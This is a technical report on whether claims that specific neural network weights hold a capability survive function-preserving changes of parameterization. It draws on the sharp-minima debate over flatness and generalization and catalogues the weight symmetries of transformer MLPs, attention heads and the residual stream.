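# Do claims that specific weights hold a capability survive changes of parameterization?

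## What it means to say that weights hold a capability

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets their values. Two networks with the same architecture can differ only in their weights, yet one adds two-digit numbers correctly and the other does not. To identify which weights are responsible, researchers make localization claims, which are statements that a capability, fact or behaviour depends on, or is located in, a specific part of the network. These claims now guide attempts to correct a model's facts, delete knowledge from it and make it smaller.

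Many sets of weights for the same architecture compute exactly the same function, and these are called equivalent weights. Some of the measurements behind localization claims give different results on equivalent weights. Whether this weakens a given claim depends on what the claim is about.

### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the layers run one after another. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient lists the loss's derivative with respect to each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Training uses the gradient to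 lower the loss over many small steps.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it, so the stream at any depth is the token's original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. A head's query and key matrices determine which positions it draws on, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. The MLP works on each position separately and consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The "neurons" of a language model are usually the units in the middle of an MLP.

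### From one weight to a whole layer

Localization claims differ widely in how many weights they cover. The smallest concern "super weights", single weights whose removal wrecks a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting them to zero in OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion weights, raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by a factor of 3,663.

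Such claims are most often about neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) took 46 tasks from language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they estimated every neuron's effect, picked the top 0.1%, and overwrote the activity of those neurons with values from an altered version of the problem. Averaged over six models, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks from the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks from different domains. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) traces the agreement between "an" and a following vowel to a far smaller group of six neurons in six layers.

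A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole residual stream, so it need not line up with any one neuron. Strictly, it belongs to the activations, but the weights write and read it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment that removed one direction from the stream at all 80 layers of a model. The rate of derailed responses of the kind under study dropped from 21 in 50 to 9 in 50, and from 23 to 5 when the fitting and testing data were swapped. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses but not the behaviour.

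One well-known claim about attention heads is that induction heads continue repeated sequences. After A B C A B, for example, they help the model predict C. Claims about whole layers are common in work on factual knowledge. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers have attributed such knowledge to the MLP weights of the middle layers.

### Three claims that sound alike

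"Arithmetic is in these neurons" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for the others.

The weakest is causal: changing this part changes the capability. The usual experiment is ablation, which removes a component, or replaces its activity with some reference value, and measures how the output changes. If the capability suffers, the part was necessary for it. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score for a part S and a behaviour B as

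necessity = 1 − (performance on B with S ablated) / (performance on B with the model intact).

They recommend comparing the part with random parts of the same size, and separately measuring specificity, which is the effect on B as a share of the summed effects on B and a set of control behaviours. Super weights show why specificity matters. Zeroing them severely damages text prediction in general, so it would be odd to conclude that these few weights hold the model's knowledge of English.

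The second claim is that this part is sufficient for the capability. To test it, the experimenter keeps S and replaces the activity of everything else. The sufficiency score is the share of the original performance that remains. A part can score high on sufficiency and close to zero on necessity. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports on three modes of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. For one mode, eight directions scored 0.98 for sufficiency, where 1 is full recovery. Removing directions in the necessity test never scored above 0.07 for any of the three modes. The signal can produce the behaviour, but removing it has little effect, presumably because the model has other routes to the same output. Induction heads have a causal effect but are not sufficient alone, because they need an earlier head to copy information about each token to the next position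 before they can find the token to repeat.

The third claim, storage, is that the capability is held in these weights and nowhere else. People usually take this to be the meaning when someone says that a model "keeps" a fact in certain weights, but it is much harder to establish than the first two claims. A part can be necessary just because information passes through it, as a cable is necessary for a telephone call. It can look sufficient because the activity that the experimenter copied into it already contained the results of earlier layers.

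*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) describes a case in which part of a model passes every ordinary test for storing a fact, yet the claim that it stores the fact still fails. For each pair of a fact and a question format (open question, multiple choice, true-or-false and so on), they searched for a small set of heads and neurons that was necessary, sufficient and specific. On facts about countries' official languages in one 7-billion-weight model, zeroing the set for a given format cut accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same facts in other formats and on other facts in the same format. Copying the set's activity into a prompt with the country's name blanked out recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. The search rewarded this separation, so the result shows that such sets exist and that they held up on rewordings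 outside the search. Still, a researcher who had tested only open questions would have concluded that the set stored the fact, even though the model could still answer true-or-false questions about it with the set zeroed.

Successfully editing a model's weights does not show that the edited weights held the capability. Hase and colleagues changed facts by editing layers other than those where a standard tracing method had located them. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example where well-chosen edits at random locations worked as well as adjusting the full model.

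### Two weights, one function

The smallest example of equivalent weights needs one neuron and two numbers:

f(x) = a · relu(b · x).

With (a, b) = (2, 3), the network outputs 6x for positive x and 0 for negative x. With (a, b) = (0.2, 30), it gives the same output for every input. But b is 1.5 times as large as a in the first network and 150 times as large in the second, so someone who ranks weights by size would call the two weights nearly equal in the first and b overwhelmingly dominant in the second.

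Setting either weight to zero makes the function zero in both files, so the causal claim "remove b and the output disappears" holds in both. But subtracting 0.1 from a reduces the first network's output from 6x to 5.7x and the second's from 6x to 3x. So even a causal claim can depend on the choice of weights, if the size of the intervention is set in the units the file uses for them.

The trick works because relu(c·z) = c·relu(z) for every positive c, so b can grow by any factor as long as a shrinks by the same one. This is rescaling, and it gives a whole curve of equivalent weights. In a wider layer each relu neuron has its own factor c, and two neurons can also trade places along with their connections. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, state the general condition. If θ stands for all the weights and g for a change to them, then

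f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every θ and every input x.

They also discuss looser versions, which preserve only the loss or only the outputs on some of the data. Only the strict version matters here, and a change that meets it is called function-preserving. Transformers allow many such changes. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, uses one of the simplest, which multiplies a head's query matrix by c and its key matrix by 1/c and leaves every output unchanged.

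A quantity is invariant under such changes if it takes the same value on all equivalent weights. In the example, the product ab is invariant, since it is 6 in both files, but the ratio b/a is not. A procedure is equivariant if the change that relates two sets of weights before it is applied also relates them afterwards, so that they still compute the same function. Suppose an editor wants to raise the slope from 6 to 9. The rule "add half of a to a" is equivariant. It gives (3, 3) in the first file and (0.3, 30) in the second, and both compute 9x. The rule "add 1 to a" is not equivariant, since it gives 9x in the first file and 36x in the second.

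Directions can be equivariant too. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) considers an invertible matrix A that changes the basis of a hidden layer. The next layer's weights W become WA⁻¹ and a direction v becomes Av. Their product WA⁻¹Av equals Wv, so the direction has the same effect on the next layer even though its coordinates are different.

*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "equivariance" only for changes to the weights that alter the network's output in a predictable way, whereas here the term refers to changes that leave the network's function unchanged.

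### Moving the weights and renaming the coordinates

Going from (2, 3) to (0.2, 30) is a symmetry. It moves to a different point in the same weight space, but the formula a · relu(b · x) stays fixed and both points give the same function.

Papers often use the same name for a second operation, which renames the coordinates of the parameter space and leaves the network as it is. For example, we can describe the same network by the logarithms of its weights, α = log a and β = log b. The point (2, 3) becomes roughly (0.69, 1.10), and the formula becomes e^α · relu(e^β · x), so the function stays the same. Putting 0.69 and 1.10 into the old formula would instead give about 0.76x. This renaming is a reparametrization in the strict sense. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes it from a symmetry, which involves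 one parameter space and one function on it, whereas a reparametrization involves two spaces, a map between them and a function on each.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one does not fix the other. Under a renaming, quantities such as the length of a gradient change unless one also converts the metric, which is the rule for measuring lengths in weight space. Kristiadi and colleagues show that writing the metric explicitly and converting it removes the inconsistencies, including those that affect measures of flatness. In the two-weight network at x = 1 and (a, b) = (2, 3), the derivatives of the output are 3 with respect to a and 2 with respect to b, so the squared length of the gradient is 9 + 4 = 13. In log coordinates both derivatives are 6, and simply adding their squares gives 72. Converting the metric divides those squares by a² = 4 and b² = 9, so the sum is 36/4 + 36/9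 = 13 again.

At (0.2, 30), the squared length is 900.04 in both the original coordinates and log coordinates with the converted ruler. Converting the ruler preserves each point's squared length when the coordinates change, but it doesn't remove the difference between the two equivalent networks, whose squared lengths are 13 and 900.04. Kristiadi and colleagues leave the analysis of symmetries to future work. Many authors, including Kim, use "reparameterization" for what this report calls a symmetry.

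### The invariance test

Localization claims should therefore be judged by whether a quantity offered as a property of the function has the same value for all equivalent weights. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, formalizes this requirement for statistics computed from a model's hidden activity and points out that it doubles as a controlled experiment. Because the inputs and outputs stay the same, any change in the statistic must come from the coordinates. Kim turns this into a procedure that first checks whether the original and rewritten models give the same outputs, up to rounding error, since the comparison is meaningless if they don't. If the outputs match, the procedure then compares the measurements and the decisions based on them.

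A measurement fails the test if it gives different results for even one pair of equivalent weights. Matching results on a few pairs are weaker evidence, and passing fully requires a proof that covers the whole class of changes. The test allows for relabelling, so if neurons 7 and 12 trade places, a claim about neuron 7 should become a claim about neuron 12. A useless measurement can also pass, such as a score that assigns 1 to every neuron. Kim notes that a selection can be the same for all equivalent weights and still harm the model's accuracy.

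The test applies only to claims about the function. Karasan limits the requirement in the same way, exempting statistics read as properties of one chosen coordinate system. Many legitimate questions concern such properties. An engineer who rounds every weight to the nearest whole number leaves (2, 3) unchanged but turns (0.2, 30) into (0, 30), which outputs zero for every input. The size of a matters to that engineer as a fact about the file. A historian of a training run may want to know which weights moved furthest and when, and equivalent weights that the run never visited are irrelevant to that question.

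## The sharp-minima counterexample

The best-known use of the invariance test concerned generalization, a network's ability to do well on data outside its training set. Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, define the generalization error as the difference between the loss on the training data and the expected loss on new data. Large networks have enough weights to memorize their training data, yet many generalize well. One popular explanation was that the weights of networks that generalize well lie in flat parts of the loss surface. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, argued in response that different weights computing the same function can lie in flat or very steep parts of that surface.

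### The flat-minima hypothesis

Training moves the weights towards a minimum, a point where no small change lowers the loss further. In *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed searching for minima inside a large connected region where the error stays roughly constant. They based this on the minimum description length principle, which favours models that take few bits to write down. Small changes to the weights barely affect the error in a flat region, so each weight can be written with fewer digits than at a sharp minimum, where small changes raise the error much more.

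The hypothesis drew wide attention after Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) used it, in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, to explain why training with large batches of examples gave worse results on new data. Practitioners had already noticed this problem, and networks were usually trained with small batches. Keskar and colleagues trained each of six networks twice, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. A deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, had a test accuracy of 63.1% with small batches and 57.8% with large ones. Its sharpness score was 12.8 with small batches and 421.8 with large ones. They suggested that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima.

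Sharpness rose with batch size in all six networks, but the size of the rise was a poor predictor of how much test accuracy fell. In a fully connected network for handwritten digits, sharpness rose from 1.2 to 205, while test accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%. Batch size itself may also not have caused the drop in accuracy. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later work that traced the accuracy gap to the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch training and closed it by adjusting that number.

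### Three definitions of flatness

Dinh and colleagues examined three measures of flatness. The first, volume ε-flatness, is the volume of the largest connected region around a minimum θ in which the loss stays below L(θ) + ε.

The second uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, and at a minimum none of them is negative. Comparing two minima requires a single number, usually either the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, or the spectral norm, which at a minimum is the largest eigenvalue.

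The third, ε-sharpness, asks how high the loss can climb within a short distance ε of the minimum:

ε-sharpness = (highest loss within distance ε − L(θ)) / (1 + L(θ)).

This slightly simplifies the score that Keskar and colleagues used. They searched a box instead of a ball, let the box grow somewhat with the size of each weight, and multiplied the result by 100.

### How rescaling changes the gradient and the Hessian

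Take a relu network with one hidden layer, with θ₁ for all the weights into that layer and θ₂ for all the weights out of it. Rescaling sends (θ₁, θ₂) to (αθ₁, θ₂/α) for some positive α. The function stays the same, so the loss does too, at every point and not just at minima:

L(θ₁, θ₂) = L(αθ₁, θ₂/α).

When we differentiate both sides with respect to θ₁, the chain rule produces a factor α on the right, so the gradient for θ₁ at the new point is 1/α times the gradient at the old one. The gradient for θ₂ is multiplied by α. If α is 10, for example, θ₁ becomes ten times larger, so a step of fixed length is a tenth as large relative to those weights and has a tenth of the effect.

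A second differentiation brings in the same factors again. If D is the diagonal matrix with 1/α in every θ₁ position and α in every θ₂ position, then

new Hessian = D · old Hessian · D.

The block of second derivatives for θ₁ shrinks by a factor of α², the block for θ₂ grows by the same factor, and the mixed block does not change.

Two weights are enough to see the effect. Let

L = (θ₁θ₂ − 1)² / 2,

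which is the squared-error loss of a one-neuron network on a single example with input 1 and target 1. The second derivatives are θ₂² for θ₁, θ₁² for θ₂, and 2θ₁θ₂ − 1 for the mixed term. At (1, 1) the loss is zero and the Hessian is

[[1, 1], [1, 1]], with trace 2.

Rescaling with α = 10 gives (10, 0.1). The loss is still zero and the network still turns every positive x into x, but the Hessian is now

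[[0.01, 1], [1, 100]], with trace 100.01.

By this measure the second minimum is fifty times as sharp as the first. Both matrices have one eigenvalue of zero, so the trace and the spectral norm coincide. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1, where the function does not change. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that such flat directions come partly from how the weights represent the function rather than from the function itself.

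If the Hessian at a minimum is not zero, rescaling can make its spectral norm arbitrarily large. The Hessian's trace is positive, so at least one of its diagonal entries is a positive number γ. If that entry belongs to a weight in θ₁, rescaling changes it to γ/α². The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as any of its diagonal entries, so choosing α below √(γ/M) pushes the norm above any target M. If the entry belongs to θ₂, a large α has the same effect. The trace grows as well, since it is at least as large as the biggest eigenvalue.

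If one of any two minima generalizes better, rescaling can make it the sharper of the two without changing its predictions on any input. Rescaling cannot always make a minimum flatter. In the two-weight example, the trace along the curve is α² + 1/α², which is never less than 2, so (1, 1) is already the flattest member of its family. The argument by Dinh and colleagues only requires making a minimum sharper.

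Dinh and colleagues extended the result to deeper networks, where rescaling can make many eigenvalues of the Hessian large at once. This addresses the objection that one steep direction among millions matters little, because a good minimum can be a wide valley with a few steep walls. Each layer's weights are multiplied by a separate factor, and the product of the factors is 1. The rescaling shrinks every layer except the one with the fewest weights, and enlarges that one to compensate. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, at least r − n eigenvalues can exceed any chosen bound.

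### Sharp by one definition, infinitely flat by another

The argument for ε-sharpness is more geometric. Suppose we shrink θ₁ until its length is ε and enlarge θ₂ to compensate. A ball of radius ε around the new point then contains a point with θ₁ = 0, where the network outputs zero for every input. The highest loss in the ball is therefore at least as high as the loss at that point.

With ε = 0.1 in the two-weight example, the loss reaches only about 0.011 within that distance of (1, 1). It reaches about 0.5 within the same distance of (10, 0.1), because a step of 0.1 can reduce the second weight to zero. The same reasoning applies to the version of the score for which Keskar and colleagues searched all directions. They also searched random 100-dimensional slices of weight space, and Dinh and colleagues said they had found no counterexample for that version.

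Volume flatness fails in the opposite way, because it is infinite for every minimum with nonzero θ₁ and θ₂. The loss stays below L(θ) + ε throughout some small cube around the minimum. Rescaling moves the cube without changing the loss at any of its points. If θ₁ contains n₁ weights and θ₂ contains n₂, rescaling multiplies the cube's volume by α^(n₁ − n₂). When n₁ and n₂ differ, a suitable α makes the volume arbitrarily large. When they are equal, the volume stays the same, but a large enough α moves the copy so far that it doesn't overlap the original. Repeating this gives infinitely many copies that don't overlap, so their total volume is infinite. Varying α continuously joins the copies into one connected region.

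For the two-weight loss with ε = 0.005, the region is the strip where θ₁θ₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The part of the strip from θ₁ = 1 to θ₁ = 10 has an area of about 0.46, as does the part from 10 to 100 and every further tenfold stretch. The total area is therefore infinite, even though the strip keeps getting thinner. If all minima are infinitely flat, we can't use flatness in this sense to distinguish good minima from bad ones.

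### A second argument, from free choice of coordinates

Dinh and colleagues add an argument that does not need relu or any symmetry. It uses the other operation from the previous section, which renames the coordinates and leaves the network alone. Let θ = g(η), where g is a smooth one-to-one map and η is the new name for the weights. At a minimum, the Hessian in the new coordinates is

JᵀHJ,

where H is the old Hessian and J is the matrix of derivatives of g. With a single weight, L = θ²/2 has curvature 1 at its minimum. If we record the weight as η = θ/10, the loss becomes 50η² and the curvature becomes 100. A map that stretches the space near one minimum and squeezes it near another can reverse their order.

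This argument applies to any model with a differentiable loss, including models in which no two sets of weights compute the same function. It is also easier to answer. Pouplin, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *On the Curvature of the Loss Landscape*, object that the flatness of both versions is measured against one fixed reference space, when each should be measured relative to its own parameter space. Transforming the metric along with the coordinates, as Kristiadi and colleagues do, removes the difference in measured flatness.

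That reply does not work against rescaling, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lie in the same space. Dinh and colleagues consider measuring distance by how much the network's behaviour changes. They point out that the symmetries make this metric singular, meaning that it assigns zero length to some directions.

Engineers also change parameterizations in practice. Weight normalization, a common training technique, writes a weight vector w as s · v/‖v‖, where s sets the length and v sets the direction. Doubling v doesn't change w, so no other weight has to compensate, but it divides the curvature with respect to v by four. Rescaling v can therefore make a minimum as flat or as sharp as one likes in these coordinates.

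### What the counterexample refuted

The two arguments rule out raw flatness as an explanation of generalization. Flatness isn't necessary, since every good minimum has sharp equivalents that are just as good. A difference in curvature also can't by itself account for a difference in test error, because curvature can change a thousandfold without changing test error.

The proofs don't settle whether flatness correlates with generalization among the networks that training produces. Dinh and colleagues grant that the minima found by standard methods tend to be flatter when they generalize well. Nobody had claimed that Keskar and colleagues' large-batch networks were rescaled copies of the small-batch ones, and training may never come near the very lopsided weights that the proofs require.

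Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights that many training runs include, gives a reason to expect this. In the two-weight example that sum is θ₁² + θ₂², which is also the trace of the Hessian at any minimum, so weight decay pushes towards (1, 1). Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, found that the plain norm of the weights, which rescaling can change arbitrarily, still helped to predict generalization in some networks trained with weight decay. They suggest that weight decay may keep the scales of the layers balanced. They also point out that penalizing a quantity can improve training even if the quantity is a poor guide to which of many finished networks generalizes best.

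### Tests of sharpness that allow for rescaling

If arbitrary scale were the only problem with sharpness, a measure that ignores scale should predict generalization well. *ASAM* (2021) proposed such a measure, adaptive sharpness, which changes each weight in proportion to its size, and reported that it was more strongly linked to generalization than raw sharpness.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier evidence came from small datasets, and tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of networks, −1 when they disagree on every pair, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Among 56 image transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and error was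 close to zero or negative, where a negative value means that flatter networks made more mistakes. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, most of which other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet, flatter versions did consistently worse on shifted data such as sketches. For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, although their error rates on one test set ranged from 45% to 95%.

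To test whether size or architecture was responsible, Andriushchenko and colleagues returned to CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, and trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers. Among convolutional networks that shared the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), sharper ones had higher test error. Across all groups, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups. Sharpness instead tracked the learning rate, the size of the training steps. A high learning rate can help a network trained from scratch and harm a fine-tuned one, so a measure that tracks it will correlate with test error positively in some settings and negatively in others.

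A simple model in the same paper shows why invariance is not enough for a sharpness measure to predict generalization. The model's predictions depend only on products of paired weights, as in the two-weight example, and each product serves as one coefficient. With a suitable choice of scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the worst-case version equals the largest absolute value. Rescaling changes neither measure, but which one predicts generalization depends on the data. The sum is a good guide when most of the true coefficients are zero, and the maximum is a good guide when all of them matter.

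Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, argue that sharpness reflects how complicated the learned function is. They trained networks from ten sets of initial weights and repeated each run with the same initial weights and data order but different aids to generalization, including SAM, a method designed to find flat minima. The table gives average results for ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Rescaling whole layers does not affect either sharpness measure, and higher values mean sharper minima.

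| Training | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The sharpest networks performed best and the flattest performed worst, but some of the baseline's flatness may come from overconfidence. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that, with the usual classification loss, sharpness keeps falling towards zero after a network has fitted all its training data, because its outputs grow more confident. The baseline fitted its training set almost perfectly, while the accuracy and generalization gap reported for the last row imply a training accuracy of about 98%. One exception to the pattern is TinyImageNet, a larger set of images, where SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3%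 to 53.7% and lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427.

A smaller experiment avoids the problem of unequal fit. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two concentric rings of points and moved the rings closer together in steps. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, yet sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. Sharpness also rose when they gave some points random labels, which forced the networks to memorize. Because high sharpness can accompany either memorization or a correct boundary through a narrow gap, sharpness alone is not enough to tell them apart.

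More recent results give some support to a modified form of the hypothesis. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports that an invariant measure tracks generalization on two small image datasets where raw sharpness does not, although the estimate it computes in practice is not exactly invariant. Cheng and colleagues paired sharpness with a measure of complexity and counted how often a network that was both flatter and simpler than another had the larger generalization gap. For a ResNet18 without normalization layers, with the norm of the weights as the complexity measure, this happened in 49.5% of cases when they used the standard Hessian trace, adjusted for the size of the weights. That is about the rate expected by chance. When they instead measured sharpness by randomly changing each weight by about half its size, the rate fell to 3.4%.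 But for one wide network without normalization, none of their sixteen pairs of measures brought the rate below 27.7%.

These results don't directly contradict those of Andriushchenko and colleagues, who looked mainly at test error and used sharpness alone. These results suggest that, if one also accounts for complexity, the loss some distance from the minimum carries information that the curvature at the minimum lacks.

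### From flatness to localization

The argument also applies to localization. Any number computed from a component's weights takes the place of flatness, and the claim that the component holds a capability takes the place of good generalization. If a function-preserving change alters the number enough to reverse the conclusion, the number alone cannot support the claim, because the network can do exactly what it could do before.

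Dinh and colleagues compared whole networks, but localization usually compares parts of one network. A counterexample for localization has to change the parts' scores by different factors, since doubling every score would leave the ranking intact. Rescaling does this because it divides the gradient for θ₁ by α and multiplies the gradient for θ₂ by α. In the two-weight example, the gradient at (2, 1) is (1, 2), so the loss is more sensitive to the second weight. At the equivalent point (0.5, 4), the gradient is (4, 0.5), so the loss is more sensitive to the first. Rescaling can also change the ranking of neurons within one layer, because each ReLU neuron has its own factor.

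Defenders of the localization claim have the same two options as defenders of flatness. They can argue that training never produces the weights that cause the problem, which requires evidence from trained networks. Or they can switch to an invariant score, but must then show that it tracks the capability. Adaptive sharpness is invariant to rescaling but still failed to predict which ImageNet models made fewer mistakes.

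## Which weight changes leave a transformer's outputs unchanged

The counterexample by Dinh and colleagues relies on ReLU, but most recent language models use other nonlinear functions. Many weight changes still leave those models' outputs unchanged, and some rearrange the weights far more thoroughly than rescaling does. How much these changes weaken a localization claim depends on which part of the model the claim is about, since some changes only renumber neurons while others mix thousands of coordinates together.

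The formulas below treat each token's vector as a column. They leave out biases, which change along with the weights they accompany.

### Neurons in the MLP

Reordering an MLP's neurons, along with their weights, doesn't change its output, because the MLP adds up their contributions. This holds for any nonlinear function, provided that all the neurons use the same one.

Rescaling preserves a transformer's outputs only for certain pairs of matrices, which Kim (2026) lists in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*. MLPs with relu allow rescaling, but MLPs with GELU, a smooth relative of relu, do not. For example, GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(2) is about 1.95, so doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes a contribution of 0.84 to about 0.98. Neurons that use tanh allow only a change of sign in both their incoming and outgoing weights, which works because tanh(−z)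 = −tanh(z).

Many recent models use SwiGLU, an MLP with three matrices called gate, up and down. Neuron i contributes

dᵢ · swish(gᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x),

where gᵢ and uᵢ are its rows in the gate and up matrices, dᵢ is its column in the down matrix, and swish is another smooth relative of relu. The contribution is proportional to uᵢ·x, so we can multiply uᵢ by c and divide dᵢ by c. Each neuron can have its own c, and c can even be negative. The gate weights have to keep their scale, because doubling the input of swish does not double its output. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs, each of those MLPs has its own separate set of rescalings, as Kim notes.

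None of these changes mixes one neuron with another. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) explains why a rotation inside a SwiGLU layer does not leave the outputs unchanged. Swish and the multiplication of gate values by up values both act on each coordinate separately, so rotating before either operation gives a different result from rotating after it.

### Inside an attention head

A head has no such nonlinear function between its paired matrices. Call its query, key, value and output matrices Q, K, V and O. When a token x looks at a token y, the head computes the score

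(Qx)ᵀ(Ky) = xᵀQᵀKy.

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head adds up the vectors OVy with those weights. The four matrices therefore matter only through two products, QᵀK and OV. For any invertible matrices A and B, we can make the changes

Q → AQ and K → (Aᵀ)⁻¹K,
V → BV and O → OB⁻¹,

and each added matrix meets its inverse inside the product.

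Suppose a head with two coordinates computes the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1). The score is 3 + 2 = 5. If A adds the second coordinate to the first, the query becomes (3, 2) and the key becomes (3, −2), so the score is still 9 − 4 = 5. But the first coordinate's contribution has risen from 3 to 9, and the second's has fallen from 2 to −4. The function alone therefore doesn't determine how much each coordinate contributes to this head's attention.

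Papers differ on which changes to the query and key weights leave a transformer's outputs unchanged. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) allows only rotations, because it applies the same matrix A to both queries and keys, which preserves their dot products only if AᵀA is the identity. Applying A to the queries and (Aᵀ)⁻¹ to the keys preserves the dot products for any invertible A.

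Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), a common way to encode each token's position, restrict A in a different way. RoPE groups the coordinates of every query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score becomes xᵀQᵀRKy, where R depends on the distance between the two tokens. Because R now sits between Aᵀ and its inverse, they cancel only if AᵀR = RAᵀ for every distance. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which matrices satisfy this when all the speeds differ. A can only rotate each pair by its own angle and scale it by its own factor. For a head with 128 coordinates, that leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. RoPE does not change the values, so B can still be any invertible matrix.

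Position encodings that are added to the input do not restrict how query and key weights can change together without changing the outputs. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the sinusoidal encoding of the original transformer.

Grouped-query attention, another common design, further restricts the weight changes that leave outputs unchanged. Several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Any change to the shared key matrix has to be undone in every query head of the group, so each group has one A and, likewise, one B. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives the count for Llama-2-70B, which has 64 query heads in 8 groups. Without RoPE, 64 separate heads would have 1,048,576 free numbers per layer on the query-key side. Grouping reduces this to 131,072, and by the paper's formula, RoPE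 reduces it further to 1,024.

Some recent models also normalize each query and key before comparing them. This rules out most of the remaining changes, because stretching some coordinate pairs more than others changes the query and key lengths that the model divides by.

Finally, reordering a layer's attention heads leaves its output unchanged, because the layer sums the heads' outputs. In grouped-query attention, the same is true of reordering whole groups or the query heads within a group.

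### The residual stream as a whole

The broadest change rotates the entire residual stream. Let U be an orthogonal matrix, so UᵀU is the identity and U preserves lengths and angles. We replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with UW and every matrix W that reads from it with WUᵀ. The stream h becomes Uh, and a reading matrix computes WUᵀUh = Wh, so the queries, keys and MLP neurons receive the same numbers as in the original network.

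Normalization is the only step that could break this symmetry. Before each attention or MLP block, most recent models apply RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Because U preserves length, RMSNorm(Uh) = U·RMSNorm(h), so the rotation passes through normalization unchanged. Skip connections carry one stream through the whole network, so the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same U. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method partly on this symmetry, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses it for private inference.

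RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, called a gain, and unequal gains do not commute with a general rotation. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if the gains stay where they are, the only rotations that preserve the outputs are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs, unless some coordinates have matching gains in every layer. The paper reports no such pair in any of five public models. To remove this restriction, we can multiply each gain into the matrices that read the result and set the gain itself to 1, which also leaves the outputs unchanged. We can then rotate freely. If a model uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to produce its output scores, an engineer first has to store two copies, because multiplying the last gains into the shared matrix would also change the embeddings.

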